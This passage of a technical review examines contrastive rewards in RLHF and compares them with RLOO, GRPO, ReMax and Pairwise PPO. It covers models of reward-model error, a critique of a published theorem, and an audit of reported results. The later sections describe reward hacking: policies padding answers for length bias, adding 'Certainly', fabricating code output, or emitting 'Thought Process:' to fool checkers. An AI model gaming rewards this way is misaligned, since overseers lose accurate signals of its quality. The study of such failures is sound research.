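The paper's text inverts this ratio, but only the formula brings the contrastive rewards back to the original scale, as intended. In the example, the raw scores average 1.15 and the contrastive rewards average 0.65, so λ is about 1.77 and the final rewards are 0.88 and 1.42, which again average 1.15.

λ is only partly comparable to a learning rate, because Shen and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser, which largely cancels the effect of multiplying the gradient by a constant. However, λ does change the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. Multiplying only the reward by λ, as their formulas imply, acts like dividing the penalty coefficient β by λ.

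The value of λ also varies during a run. Let $m$ be the average stored baseline over all prompts and $\Delta$ the policy's average lead over it. Ignoring the lag in the running means, the formula becomes

$$\lambda = \frac{m + \Delta}{\Delta} = 1 + \frac{m}{\Delta}$$

With $m = 0.5$, as in the example, a lead of 0.05 gives λ = 11, a lead of 0.5 gives 2, and a lead of 2 gives 1.25. The effective KL penalty rises from about 0.005 to 0.025 and then 0.04, so it constrains the policy least at the start.

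The formula breaks down at the start of training. The policy begins as the SFT model, so its responses score about the same on average as the baseline responses, and the denominator is close to zero. Suppose the scores on each prompt have a standard deviation of 1. The average contrastive reward over 64 responses to different prompts is then typically about 0.14 above or below zero. If the average were −0.05, λ would be −9, and training would penalize responses for beating their baselines. Using different sampling settings for the baseline and training responses could move the average away from zero, but the shift could be positive or negative.

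Shen and colleagues mention no safeguard, such as a minimum for the denominator or a warm-up period, and their paper doesn't link to code that might contain one. Their models evidently learned something, so the implementation may handle the first updates in a way the paper doesn't describe.

The numerator is also a problem because it depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. Adding 10 to every score leaves the contrastive rewards unchanged but raises λ in the example from 1.77 to about 17, and subtracting 2 from every score makes λ negative. A developer could avoid most of this problem by first shifting the reward model's scores so that the SFT model's responses average zero over all prompts. Then $m$ is zero, and λ stays near 1 once the policy scores clearly higher than the SFT model.

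### Where the idea came from

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (OpenAI, 2019) used the starting model as a reference point, scaling the reward to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over that model's responses. InstructGPT's reference point was the average score of human demonstrations, which it set to zero. Both used one constant for all prompts, whereas a contrastive reward uses a separate one for each prompt. The 2019 formula averages over prompts as well as responses, although Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work as setting the mean to zero for every prompt, which would be almost the same as a contrastive reward.

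Comparing outputs for the same input goes back at least to *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016). For each image, the model wrote one caption by random sampling and another greedily, by taking the most likely word at each step. The sampled caption's reward was its score minus the greedy caption's score, so training favoured only captions that scored higher than what the model would normally produce. On a public captioning leaderboard, this raised the best CIDEr score, which measures similarity to human captions, from 104.9 to 114.7.

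Rennie and colleagues also give the standard proof that a baseline is harmless. If $b$ does not depend on the sampled response, its average contribution to the update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)\big] = b\,\nabla\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The average update stays the same, and a good choice of $b$ makes individual updates less noisy. The proof applies to both stored averages and greedy captions, but it requires responses from the current policy.

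Separate research on learning from wrong labels supplied the argument that subtraction makes training more robust. Liu and Guo developed the peer loss for classifiers, which rewards agreement with noisy labels only where it exceeds the agreement expected by chance. *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) extended it to reinforcement learning. Suppose three noisy labels are 1 and a fourth is 0, and a policy has memorised all four. Its plain agreement is 1. One of its actions, chosen at random, matches a randomly chosen label with probability $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$. Subtracting this gives a corrected agreement of 0.375.

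For reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues subtract a reward drawn at random from the whole environment. In RLHF, this would mean subtracting the score of a response to some other prompt. The average amount subtracted would be the same for every prompt, so it would not reverse the order in the carpet example. Shen and colleagues cite this work as an inspiration, and Hongyi Guo and Yang Liu co-wrote both papers. Shen and colleagues introduced the comparison with responses to the same prompt, and their theorem about noisy rewards builds on the earlier analysis.

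### Baselines that move with the policy

Other methods compare a response with what the current policy writes. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied to RLHF, samples $k$ responses to a prompt and gives each one the value

$$r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

Leaving out the response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that response, as the proof above requires. GRPO includes that reward in the average, which only multiplies RLOO's value by $(G-1)/G$ for a group of $G$ responses. This factor is 0.75 for four responses and 0.98 for the 64 in *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a larger effect. In a group of two, responses that score 2.51 and 2.49 get +1 and −1, the same as if they had scored 5 and 0.

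*ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) brought the greedy baseline from image captioning to RLHF. In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), the policy generates two responses, and each serves as the baseline for the other.

Suppose training has raised the average score on the wine question from 2.0 to 3.0. The policy writes four responses, which score 2.5, 3.1, 2.9 and 3.5, and its greedy response scores 3.2. The last column of the table shows the value each method gives to the worst of the four, before any rescaling by λ. Pairwise PPO compares this worst response with the second one.

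| Method | Source of the baseline | Fixed or moving | Baseline responses | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive reward | SFT model | Fixed | 5 | Sampling before training; a critic | +0.50 |
| RLOO | Current policy | Moving | The other *k* − 1 | Several fresh responses per prompt | −0.67 |
| ReMax | Current policy, greedy | Moving | 1 | One fresh response used only for comparison | −0.70 |
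| GRPO | Current policy | Moving | The whole group | Many fresh responses per prompt | −1.39 |
| Pairwise PPO | Current policy | Moving | 1 | Two fresh responses per prompt | −0.60 |

This response is good only relative to the fixed baseline, because it beats the SFT model's responses but is worse than what the policy now usually writes. Contrastive rewards therefore depend on PPO's critic to correct for the policy's progress. Once the critic predicts an average reward of about 1.0 for this prompt, this response gets an advantage of about −0.5. As another remedy, Shen and colleagues suggest that future work start a second round of training with new baseline responses from the improved policy.

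A fixed baseline helps when generating responses takes a lot of compute, because training needs only one fresh response per prompt. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) also points out that moving baselines based on small groups are noisy. If scores on a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, the average of three other responses is typically off by 0.58, and the average of 63 by 0.13. A stored average of five responses is typically off by about 0.45. That error is the same every time the prompt comes up, but the critic can learn to compensate for it.

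### What the moving baselines cost and gain

None of the four moving-baseline methods needs a critic. Li and colleagues estimate that dropping the critic saves about half of the memory PPO uses. ReMax generates two responses per update instead of PPO's one, but trains one network instead of two, so it is faster whenever generating a response takes less time than training one network on it.

ReMax was faster than PPO in tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. With the same memory-saving technique on four processors, PPO spent 5.1 seconds generating responses and 52.9 seconds training per update, while ReMax spent 10.6 and 25.8 seconds. A full pass through the data took 6.0 hours with PPO and 2.8 hours with ReMax. With long reasoning responses, generation can take longer than training, and ReMax would then lose its speed advantage.

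Li and colleagues also tried REINFORCE, the algorithm that ReMax builds on, without any baseline. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, its gradients varied widely and the reward hardly improved. Adding the greedy baseline fixed both problems. On the larger model, ReMax and PPO reached the same average reward, 5.13, and GPT-4 preferred ReMax's answers in 63.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. However, on the test prompts from the training dataset, ReMax's responses averaged 178 tokens and PPO's 132, so a preference for longer answers may explain part of ReMax's lead on AlpacaEval.

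Ahmadian and colleagues argued that much of PPO is unnecessary in RLHF, because training starts from an SFT model that is already good and the updates are not very noisy. In their runs, clipping affected less than 5% of each batch on average, and removing it made no meaningful difference. RLOO beat PPO and DPO on every dataset and model they tested. But in Noukhovitch and colleagues' experiments, RLOO performed much worse when it trained on responses from older versions of the model.

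Wu and colleagues give a theoretical argument for comparing responses directly. They prove that adding a different constant to each prompt's scores can change PPO's updates, because a critic with the same starting point has to learn the new constants. Pairwise PPO uses only differences between scores on the same prompt, so the constants don't affect its updates. Contrastive rewards also cancel the constants, but multiplying by λ makes the rewards depend on them again. In dialogue tests, GPT-4 preferred the 6-billion-parameter model trained with Pairwise PPO to the one trained with PPO in 57% of comparisons.

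Some methods fall between fixed and moving baselines. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which studies image generation, keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt. These statistics require no extra samples and follow changes in the policy with some delay. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), the policy writes two responses per prompt, and a small predictor estimates the baseline for each response from the model's internal activity while it wrote the other.

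### Other uses of the word "contrastive"

DPO is often called a contrastive loss because it raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. Both responses enter the gradient, so the policy trains directly on each. With contrastive rewards, the policy never trains on the baseline responses, and only their scores are used. A developer could therefore delete the texts after scoring them, though keeping them allows rescoring with a better reward model.

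Pairwise PPO is closer to DPO, because both methods push the policy towards one response and away from the other. In Pairwise PPO, the strength of the push depends on the gap between the two rewards, so a pair with nearly equal rewards has little effect. DPO uses only the label saying which response was preferred, and its push weakens as the policy raises that response's probability relative to the other's.

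Contrastive learning can also refer to a way of training the reward model. Shen and colleagues cite work that uses it to help reward models distinguish good responses from bad ones. This training changes the reward model's scores before policy training starts. A contrastive reward leaves the reward model unchanged, so a developer could use both methods.

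## Which reward errors can subtracting a baseline remove?

Subtracting a baseline removes errors that affect every response to a prompt equally. If the reward model scores all answers to a question about carpets 3 points too high, it also scores the baseline answers 3 points too high, and subtracting them cancels the error. An error that favours one answer over another stays in the reward, and the policy can learn to exploit it.

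### What subtraction cannot change

Let $b(x)$ be any number that depends on the prompt but not on the new response. Subtracting it from the reward turns the RLHF objective into

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - b(x)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big) - \mathbb{E}_x\big[b(x)\big]$$

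The last term doesn't contain the policy, so the two objectives differ by a constant. They have the same gradient everywhere and the same optimal policy. This is true of any such baseline, even a badly chosen one. The argument applies only when the current policy generates the responses. If they come from an earlier policy or a fixed dataset, a baseline can change the average update.

A contrastive reward can therefore help only by changing how training reaches the optimum, or how far it gets in a limited run. The most familiar benefit is less noisy updates. Suppose the policy gives a good and a bad response equally often, the reward model scores them 11 and 10, and a single parameter (the log-odds of the good response) sets their probabilities. Each sampled response pushes this parameter by its reward times +0.5 if it is good, or −0.5 if it is bad. The pushes are +5.5 and −5.0, with an average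 of +0.25 and a standard deviation of 5.25. It takes 441 samples to bring the typical error in the estimated average down to 0.25, the size of the average itself. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 makes both pushes exactly +0.25, so one sample is enough.

In this example, the standard deviation is half the distance between the baseline and the policy's average reward. A baseline reduces noise only if it is closer to that average than zero is. In the earlier example of dried paint, the stored average was −1.0. If training raises the policy's average reward on that prompt to 0.2, the average contrastive reward is 1.2, so subtracting the stored average would make the updates noisier.

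PPO's critic complicates this. If it predicts the average raw reward $V$ perfectly, it will predict $V - b$ once the developer subtracts $b$, and the advantage is the same in both cases:

$$(r - b) - (V - b) = r - V$$

In PPO, the stored average therefore helps only to the extent that the critic's estimates are wrong. It can still be useful early in training or on prompts the critic has rarely been trained on.

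Clipping can also change the result, because it limits probability increases for tokens with a positive advantage and decreases for tokens with a negative one. If the subtraction changes the sign of an advantage, clipping drops different tokens from the update. This doesn't affect the first update from a batch, when every probability ratio is still 1. The rescaling factor λ changes the result more directly, through its effect on the KL penalty.

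Finally, subtracting a baseline can change which prompts have the most influence in a finite training run. Without it, prompts with very high or low raw scores produce large, noisy gradients, which can obscure the signal from other prompts in the same batch. The AdamW optimiser, which Shen and colleagues used, also takes smaller steps in a consistent direction when gradients are noisy. In the example above, with a batch of 64 responses, the average step is about a third as large without the baseline as with it.

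### A binary model of reward errors

To study how subtracting a baseline affects reward errors, Shen and colleagues assume that every response is either good or bad, and that the reward model gives it a reward of either 1 or 0. The model gives a bad response a reward of 1 with probability $c_0$ (a false positive) and a good response a reward of 0 with probability $c_1$ (a false negative). These probabilities can differ between prompts, but for any one prompt, $c_0$ is the same for all bad responses and $c_1$ is the same for all good ones.

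Let $p$ be the chance that a new response is good. Its average score is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = p\,(1-c_1) + (1-p)\,c_0 = c_0 + (1-c_0-c_1)\,p$$

If a baseline response is good with probability $q$, its average score is $c_0 + (1-c_0-c_1)\,q$. Subtracting one from the other gives the average contrastive reward:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_c] = (1-c_0-c_1)(p-q)$$

Sampling more baseline responses makes the stored average less noisy but doesn't change this result. In the table, 70% of new responses and 50% of baseline responses are good, so the true lead is always 0.20.

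| False positives $c_0$ | False negatives $c_1$ | Average new score | Average baseline score | Average contrastive reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.50 | −0.04 |

Subtracting the baseline removes the prompt-level offset $c_0$ but leaves the factor $1-c_0-c_1$. The third row has the highest raw scores even though its reward model is less reliable than those in the first two. Subtraction removes that misleading advantage but doesn't restore the lost part of the true lead. In the last row, the reward model is wrong more often than right, so the better policy gets a negative contrastive reward.

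A good response to a prompt outscores a bad one by $1-c_0-c_1$ on average, with or without a baseline, so the subtraction doesn't cause the shrinkage.

### The published theorem

The second version of Shen and colleagues' paper, dated 14 March 2024, has a more complicated formula. According to its Theorem 3.1,

$$\mathbb{E}[r_c] = (1-c_0-c_1)\cdot \Pr(r \neq r_{\text{base}})\cdot(2p-1)$$

where $r_{\text{base}}$ is the score of a baseline response. The first factor is the same as in the derivation above. The second is how often the two scores differ, and the third depends on the quality of the new responses alone. The true quality $q$ of the baseline responses enters only through the second factor, which is never negative. The formula therefore predicts a positive average contrastive reward whenever more than half of the new responses are good and the reward model is better than chance, even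 if the baseline responses were better.

The theorem assumes a form of conditional independence between the two scores, given the true quality of the new response. Two responses that the policies write and the reward model scores independently meet this assumption. Suppose 80% of both new and baseline responses are good and both error rates are 0.1. Each score is then 1 with probability 0.74, so the average contrastive reward must be zero. The theorem's formula gives

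$$0.8 \times (2 \times 0.74 \times 0.26) \times 0.6 \approx 0.18$$

If 95% of the baseline responses are good instead, the true average is −0.12, but the formula gives +0.16.

The proof wrongly infers that the two scores agree equally often for good and bad new responses. In the example with equal quality, they agree 69% of the time when the new response is good and 31% of the time when it is bad. The proof also has a notation error. It writes $c_0$ instead of $c_1$ for the chance that a good response scores 0, and makes the reverse substitution for bad responses.

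The formula is correct if the two error rates are equal and the chance of disagreement does not depend on the new response's quality or score. For independent responses, the second condition generally means that the baseline responses must score 1 exactly half the time. With equal error rates, $q$ is then 0.5, and the formula reduces to $(1-c_0-c_1)(p-0.5)$, as in the simpler derivation.

### Which of the claimed benefits hold up?

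Shen and colleagues write that using contrastive rewards penalises uncertain rewards, makes training more robust, encourages improvement over the baseline, adjusts for task difficulty, and reduces variance in PPO. The error in the theorem doesn't rule out any of these benefits, since the simpler formula keeps the factor for noise, but most of them are weaker than they sound.

Variance reduction is the best-supported effect of subtracting a baseline. It depends on the stored average reward staying reasonably close to the policy's current rewards, and on the critic not having already learned the same baseline.

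Subtracting a baseline makes the reward *robust* to prompt offsets, which are errors that raise or lower the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount. A developer doesn't need to know the size of each offset, because it is also in the baseline responses' scores and cancels in the subtraction.

Contrastive rewards impose a *penalty on uncertainty* in the sense that they are smaller on prompts where the scores are less reliable. But raw rewards already distinguish less between good and bad responses on those prompts, so subtraction doesn't make the policy any more cautious there. Rescaling by λ preserves only differences in reliability between prompts. If every prompt is equally noisy, it can undo the penalty by scaling the shrunken rewards back up. With $c_0 = 0.2$ and $c_1 = 0.1$, λ is $0.69/0.14$, or about 4.9, and a good response beats a bad one by 3.45 on average after rescaling.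 With a perfect reward model, λ and the gap would both be 3.5.

*Encouraging improvement* and *adjusting for difficulty* describe what the contrastive reward measures, which is how far a response scored above the SFT model's average for that prompt. Subtracting this baseline doesn't change the average update on each prompt, so any practical effect again has to come from less noise, the critic, clipping or λ.

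### Does random noise only slow training down?

Later work has studied the factor $1-c_0-c_1$ mostly in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic checker scores answers 1 if correct and 0 if not. This setting fits the binary model better than RLHF does, because reward models give continuous scores. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, shows how much the factor can vary. On the MATH-500 benchmark, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a factor of about 0.90. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives a factor of about 0.50.

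Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how this factor, which they call $J$, affects GRPO. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which removes $c_0$, and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, a good response then has a higher advantage than a bad one by $J/\sigma$. In a simplified model with only good and bad responses, the share $p$ of good ones changes at the rate

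$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Everything except $J$ is positive, so its sign determines the direction. If $J$ is above zero, the policy approaches perfect accuracy, and noise only affects how fast. If $J$ is zero, there is no systematic change, and if it is negative, the policy learns to give bad responses. The share of good responses also stays at zero if it starts there, since the policy then has no good responses to reinforce.

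Even in this optimistic model, false negatives can slow training substantially. Without them, the share of bad responses eventually falls as the inverse square of training time, so training ten times as long reduces it a hundredfold, compared with only tenfold when there are false negatives.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python code while randomly flipping some of the test results. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model reached 20.8% without noise, but at $J = 0.3$ it reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives. False positives may have lowered accuracy more partly because frequent undeserved rewards increase the standard deviation, which reduces $J/\sigma$ in the formula. For example, when only 10% of responses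 are correct and $J$ is 0.3, $J/\sigma$ is 1.8 if all errors are false negatives and 0.7 if all are false positives.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards reversed for only 30%, even though $J$ was still 0.4. The sign of $J$ is therefore not enough to predict whether a real training run will succeed.

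The prediction that noise leaves the final result unchanged also depends on having no KL penalty. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of a good response by $\exp(J/\beta)$. Suppose the reference policy gives good responses half of the time and β = 1. The optimal policy then gives them 73% of the time with a perfect reward and 67% of the time with $J = 0.7$. The noise acts like dividing the reward by about 1.4, so the optimal policy stays closer to the reference policy. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives good responses more than 99.9% of the time with either reward, so the loss from noise is negligible.

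### Estimating the error rates

If a developer knows the error rates, a simple formula can undo the shrinkage on average. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, replace each observed reward by

$$\hat r = \frac{r - c_0}{1-c_0-c_1}$$

With $c_0 = 0.2$ and $c_1 = 0.1$, a reward of 1 becomes 1.14 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.29. The average reward is then exactly 1 for good responses and 0 for bad ones, although individual rewards are still wrong as often as before.

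El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of two reward models on a held-out 20% of the training data from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They changed the numbers in half of the correct answers to create wrong ones, then converted each model's scores to 0 or 1 and counted the mistakes. AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of the correct ones, while Llama3.1-8B-ORM accepted 21.6% and rejected 32.4%. The table shows the accuracy of two small language models after training with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

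| Policy | Reward model | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 52.5% | 59.2% |

The largest gain was 6.7 percentage points. On programming tasks, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

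These gains may not come from correcting mistakes. Subtracting the group average already removes $c_0$, so the correction only divides each advantage by $1-c_0-c_1$. El Mansouri and colleagues use one pair of error rates for all prompts, so the correction multiplies every advantage by the same constant, about 1.7 for AceMath and 2.2 for the other reward model. A developer could get the same effect by lowering β and raising the learning rate. A comparison with uncorrected training in which both are well tuned would show whether estimating the error rates adds anything.

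One result with artificial noise supports this suspicion. When El Mansouri and colleagues flipped 10% of the rewards for wrong answers and 20% of those for correct ones, Llama-3.2-1B trained with the correction reached 71.0%, compared with 65.7% when trained with perfect rewards. They suggest the correction also acts as regularisation. Alternatively, the original settings may have made the updates too weak for this model.

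Ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any constant multiplier, so El Mansouri and colleagues add a second step that estimates what the standard deviation would be without noise. With Llama3.1-8B-ORM as the reward model, Qwen3-0.6B reached 76.5% without correction, 72.8% with the first step alone and 79.1% with both. They interpret this as evidence that both steps are necessary, but by their own analysis the first step alone should make no difference to GRPO. The 3.7-point gap between the first two results probably reflects variation between runs or a detail of the code, and it is larger than several of the reported gains.

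The estimated error rates can also become outdated. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. If it accepted 90% of correct answers from both models, its factor would fall from 0.58 to 0.07. A correction based on the first value would be far too small by the end of training.

### Errors that favour one response over another

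The binary model treats all bad responses to a prompt alike, but a reward model can consistently overrate some of them. Its score for a response can be written as the response's true quality $u(x,y)$, plus an offset $a(x)$ for the prompt, plus an error $e(x,y)$ that depends on the response. The contrastive reward is then

$$r_c(x,y) = u(x,y) + e(x,y) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_j \big[u(x,y_j^{\text{base}}) + e(x,y_j^{\text{base}})\big]$$

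The offset $a(x)$ cancels. The sum is the same for every new response to the prompt, so it can't change how those responses compare, but the error $e(x,y)$ remains in full.

Two answers to the question about red wine are equally good, but one is padded with 200 extra words. As in the earlier example, the reward model adds half a point for every 100 words, so it gives the short answer 2.0 and the long one 3.0. If the stored average is 2.0, the contrastive rewards are 0 and 1.0. The long answer still leads by a full point, and at β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies its probability relative to the short answer by about 22,000. If every SFT response were padded too, the stored average would rise to 3.0 and the contrastive rewards would be −1.0 and 0, which leaves the gap unchanged. Multiplying by λ increases the length bonus along with everything else.

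Comparing a response with others from the current policy doesn't solve this problem either. If all four answers in a GRPO group are equally good but two are padded, the padded ones get positive advantages and the others get negative ones. As padding spreads to every answer, the advantages shrink to zero, so training doesn't remove the padding.

A policy that exploits such an error can earn a positive contrastive reward while getting worse. Suppose half of the SFT responses are good and the reward model's error rates on them are $c_0 = 0.2$ and $c_1 = 0.1$, so the average baseline score is 0.55. The policy then learns to use confident-sounding phrases, which raise $c_0$ to 0.5 on its own responses, but only 40% of those responses are good. Its average score is $0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.66$, so the average contrastive reward is +0.11. The offset no longer cancels because the new responses have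 a different error rate from the stored ones.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, showed this difference between random and exploitable errors in controlled experiments. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a variant of GRPO, which measures each reward relative to its group's average. They used a program to judge the answers accurately, then added specific errors to its judgements.

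Randomly rejecting correct answers or accepting wrong ones delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. The same was true when the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, because the models learned to avoid that format. Accepting answers that were close to correct had a more lasting effect. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Almost all responses then earned the same reward, so comparing responses within a group provided little training signal, and accuracy stopped improving.

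Some checkers accepted any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it to otherwise normal solutions, and their accuracy levelled off too early. When it was "python", they wrote code and then made up its output. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with an error-free checker. The checker's average error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues found that one checker caused a collapse even though it made fewer errors than another that caused only a plateau.

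According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage in these experiments depended on how much of an advantage the word gave a response and how often the starting model already used it. A word that fooled the checker only half the time didn't give enough of an advantage for the models to exploit it. They also describe an unplanned case in which a language model judge tended to accept responses that opened as if about to reason through the problem. By the end of training, 94% of the policy's outputs were "Thought Process:".

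The distinction is harder to draw for a learned reward model. The model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so all of its errors depend on the response. They act like random noise only while the policy can't learn a pattern in them. A mistake about one unusual sentence may never matter, but a bias toward long answers is easy to learn and applies to almost every prompt.

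## Did contrastive rewards improve the trained models?

In the one published test of the method, models trained with contrastive rewards beat those trained with ordinary PPO on every task, though some leads were too small to measure reliably. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the optimal policy, so the case for the method depends mostly on these results. They come from models with 7 billion parameters, and some of the published figures are inconsistent with one another. No later work seems to have repeated the experiment.

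### How the experiment worked

Shen and colleagues trained Llama 7B on three preference datasets. Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains 161,000 conversations in two subsets, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, which the researchers mixed for training. OpenAI's summarisation dataset has 117,000 training examples, each a Reddit post with two summaries. The third was a PKU safety dataset, from which they kept 95,000 pairs whose preferred answer also had a "safe" label.

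On each dataset, they compared contrastive rewards (with five baseline responses per prompt) against the SFT model, DPO and ordinary PPO. They kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts. Those scores probably came from the reward model used in training. If so, choosing checkpoints this way is risky, because reward hacking also raises the scores.

### Ratings by GPT-4 and by people

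GPT-4 compared each pair of responses once in each order, and inconsistent verdicts counted as ties. For a second, "human-assisted" rating, the researchers kept GPT-4's verdict where it was consistent and had three people vote on the rest. They used 100 prompts each for harmlessness, helpfulness and summaries. The paper doesn't give the number for PKU, but the reported percentages are consistent with 300 prompts.

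The table shows the results against PPO. The lead is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, with a 95% margin for sampling error.

| Task | Wins / ties / losses, human-assisted | Lead, human-assisted | Lead, GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 32.4 / 52.9 / 14.7 | 17.7 ± 13 | 11.0 ± 11 |
| Helpfulness | 58.0 / 7.0 / 35.0 | 23.0 ± 18 | 9.8 ± 11 |
| Summaries | 59.0 / 13.0 / 31.0 | 28.0 ± 18 | 27.0 ± 13 |
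| PKU safety | 36.7 / 32.7 / 30.6 | 6.1 ± 9 | 7.1 ± 7 |

The margins are calculated by counting each win as +1, each tie as 0 and each loss as −1. With a share $w$ of wins and $l$ of losses over $n$ prompts, the standard error of the lead is

$$\sqrt{\frac{w + l - (w-l)^2}{n}}$$

For harmlessness, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.44/100}$, or 6.6 points, and the margin of error is about twice that. Only the lead on summaries is clearly above zero in both ratings. In the human-assisted rating, it would take about 700 prompts for the lead on PKU to exceed its margin. The margins also leave out differences between training runs, which could be large, and Shen and colleagues report no repeated runs.

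They describe the overall result as a margin of about 20% over PPO, as judged by human annotators. Much of that margin comes from GPT-4, because people voted only where GPT-4 was undecided. Subtracting GPT-4's consistent verdicts from the human-assisted totals gives the human votes, which added 20 wins and 19 losses on summaries, and wins on 12% of prompts and losses on 13% on PKU. Over all four tasks, people preferred contrastive rewards on roughly 95 prompts and PPO on 81, a difference that could easily be chance. A near-even split isn't surprising, since these were presumably the closest pairs, but it means the human-assisted rating adds little support independent of GPT-4.

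The leads over the other two models varied widely. By the human-assisted rating, the model trained with contrastive rewards led the SFT model by 53.9 points on harmlessness, 45.1 on helpfulness, 29.0 on summaries and 12.7 on PKU. It led the DPO model by 11.8 points on harmlessness, 58.8 on helpfulness, 23.0 on summaries and 2.3 on PKU.

### Figures that don't add up

The helpfulness result against PPO appears twice in the paper with different values. The main results give 58.0% wins, 7.0% ties and 35.0% losses, a lead of 23.0 points. The test of different numbers of baseline responses gives 48.0%, 22.5% and 29.5%, a lead of 18.5 points. The second set is probably right, because the other human-assisted percentages for HH-RLHF fit a sample of 102 prompts, while the first set doesn't and is identical to the figures for the comparison with DPO on summaries. The estimate of 95 votes to 81 uses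 the second set.

The percentages for summaries against PPO add up to 103. If only one of them is wrong, the true lead is 25, 28 or 31 points, so the conclusion still holds. At least one figure in the comparison with the SFT model on summaries is probably wrong too. GPT-4 alone gives 61 wins and 3 losses, while the human-assisted rating gives 61 and 32. If both were right, people would have preferred the SFT model in 29 of the undecided cases and the new model in none, which is hard to believe.

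### Two reward models as judges

Shen and colleagues also used two public reward models, UltraRM-13B and PairRM, to compare the responses. They tested 500 prompts each for HH-RLHF and PKU, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points, and 200 for summaries, which gives about 6. The table shows how often each judge preferred the model trained with contrastive rewards.

| Dataset | UltraRM, against SFT | UltraRM, against PPO | PairRM, against SFT | PairRM, against PPO |
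|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 74.8% | 54.4% | 71.8% | 77.2% |
| Summaries | 97.5% | 74.0% | 71.3% | 75.5% |
| PKU safety | 65.8% | 51.8% | 72.0% | 76.3% |

Contrastive rewards did better than PPO on summaries by every judge's results, but the size of the gain on the other datasets depends on the judge. By UltraRM's scores, PPO alone achieved 98% of the improvement that the model trained with contrastive rewards made over the SFT model on HH-RLHF, and 87% on PKU, so contrastive rewards added little. In PairRM's comparisons, the model trained with contrastive rewards won by a wide margin on all three datasets. It beat PPO more often than it beat the SFT model, which suggests that, by PairRM's standards, PPO had made the models worse.

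This disagreement is awkward because both judges trained on the same dataset, UltraFeedback. According to Shen and colleagues, UltraFeedback includes most of the data in their three datasets. The judges could therefore share some errors with the reward models used in training, and a policy that exploited those errors would score well with both judges.

### Benchmarks

For two public benchmarks, the researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct instead of Llama. On MT-Bench, where a judge model scores answers in conversations out of 10, the model trained with contrastive rewards scored 6.90, compared with 6.88 for PPO, 6.83 for the starting model and 6.68 for DPO. Its 0.02 lead over PPO is negligible. It beat Llama-2-70b-chat, which scored 6.86, by only 0.04, though the paper calls this "a big margin".

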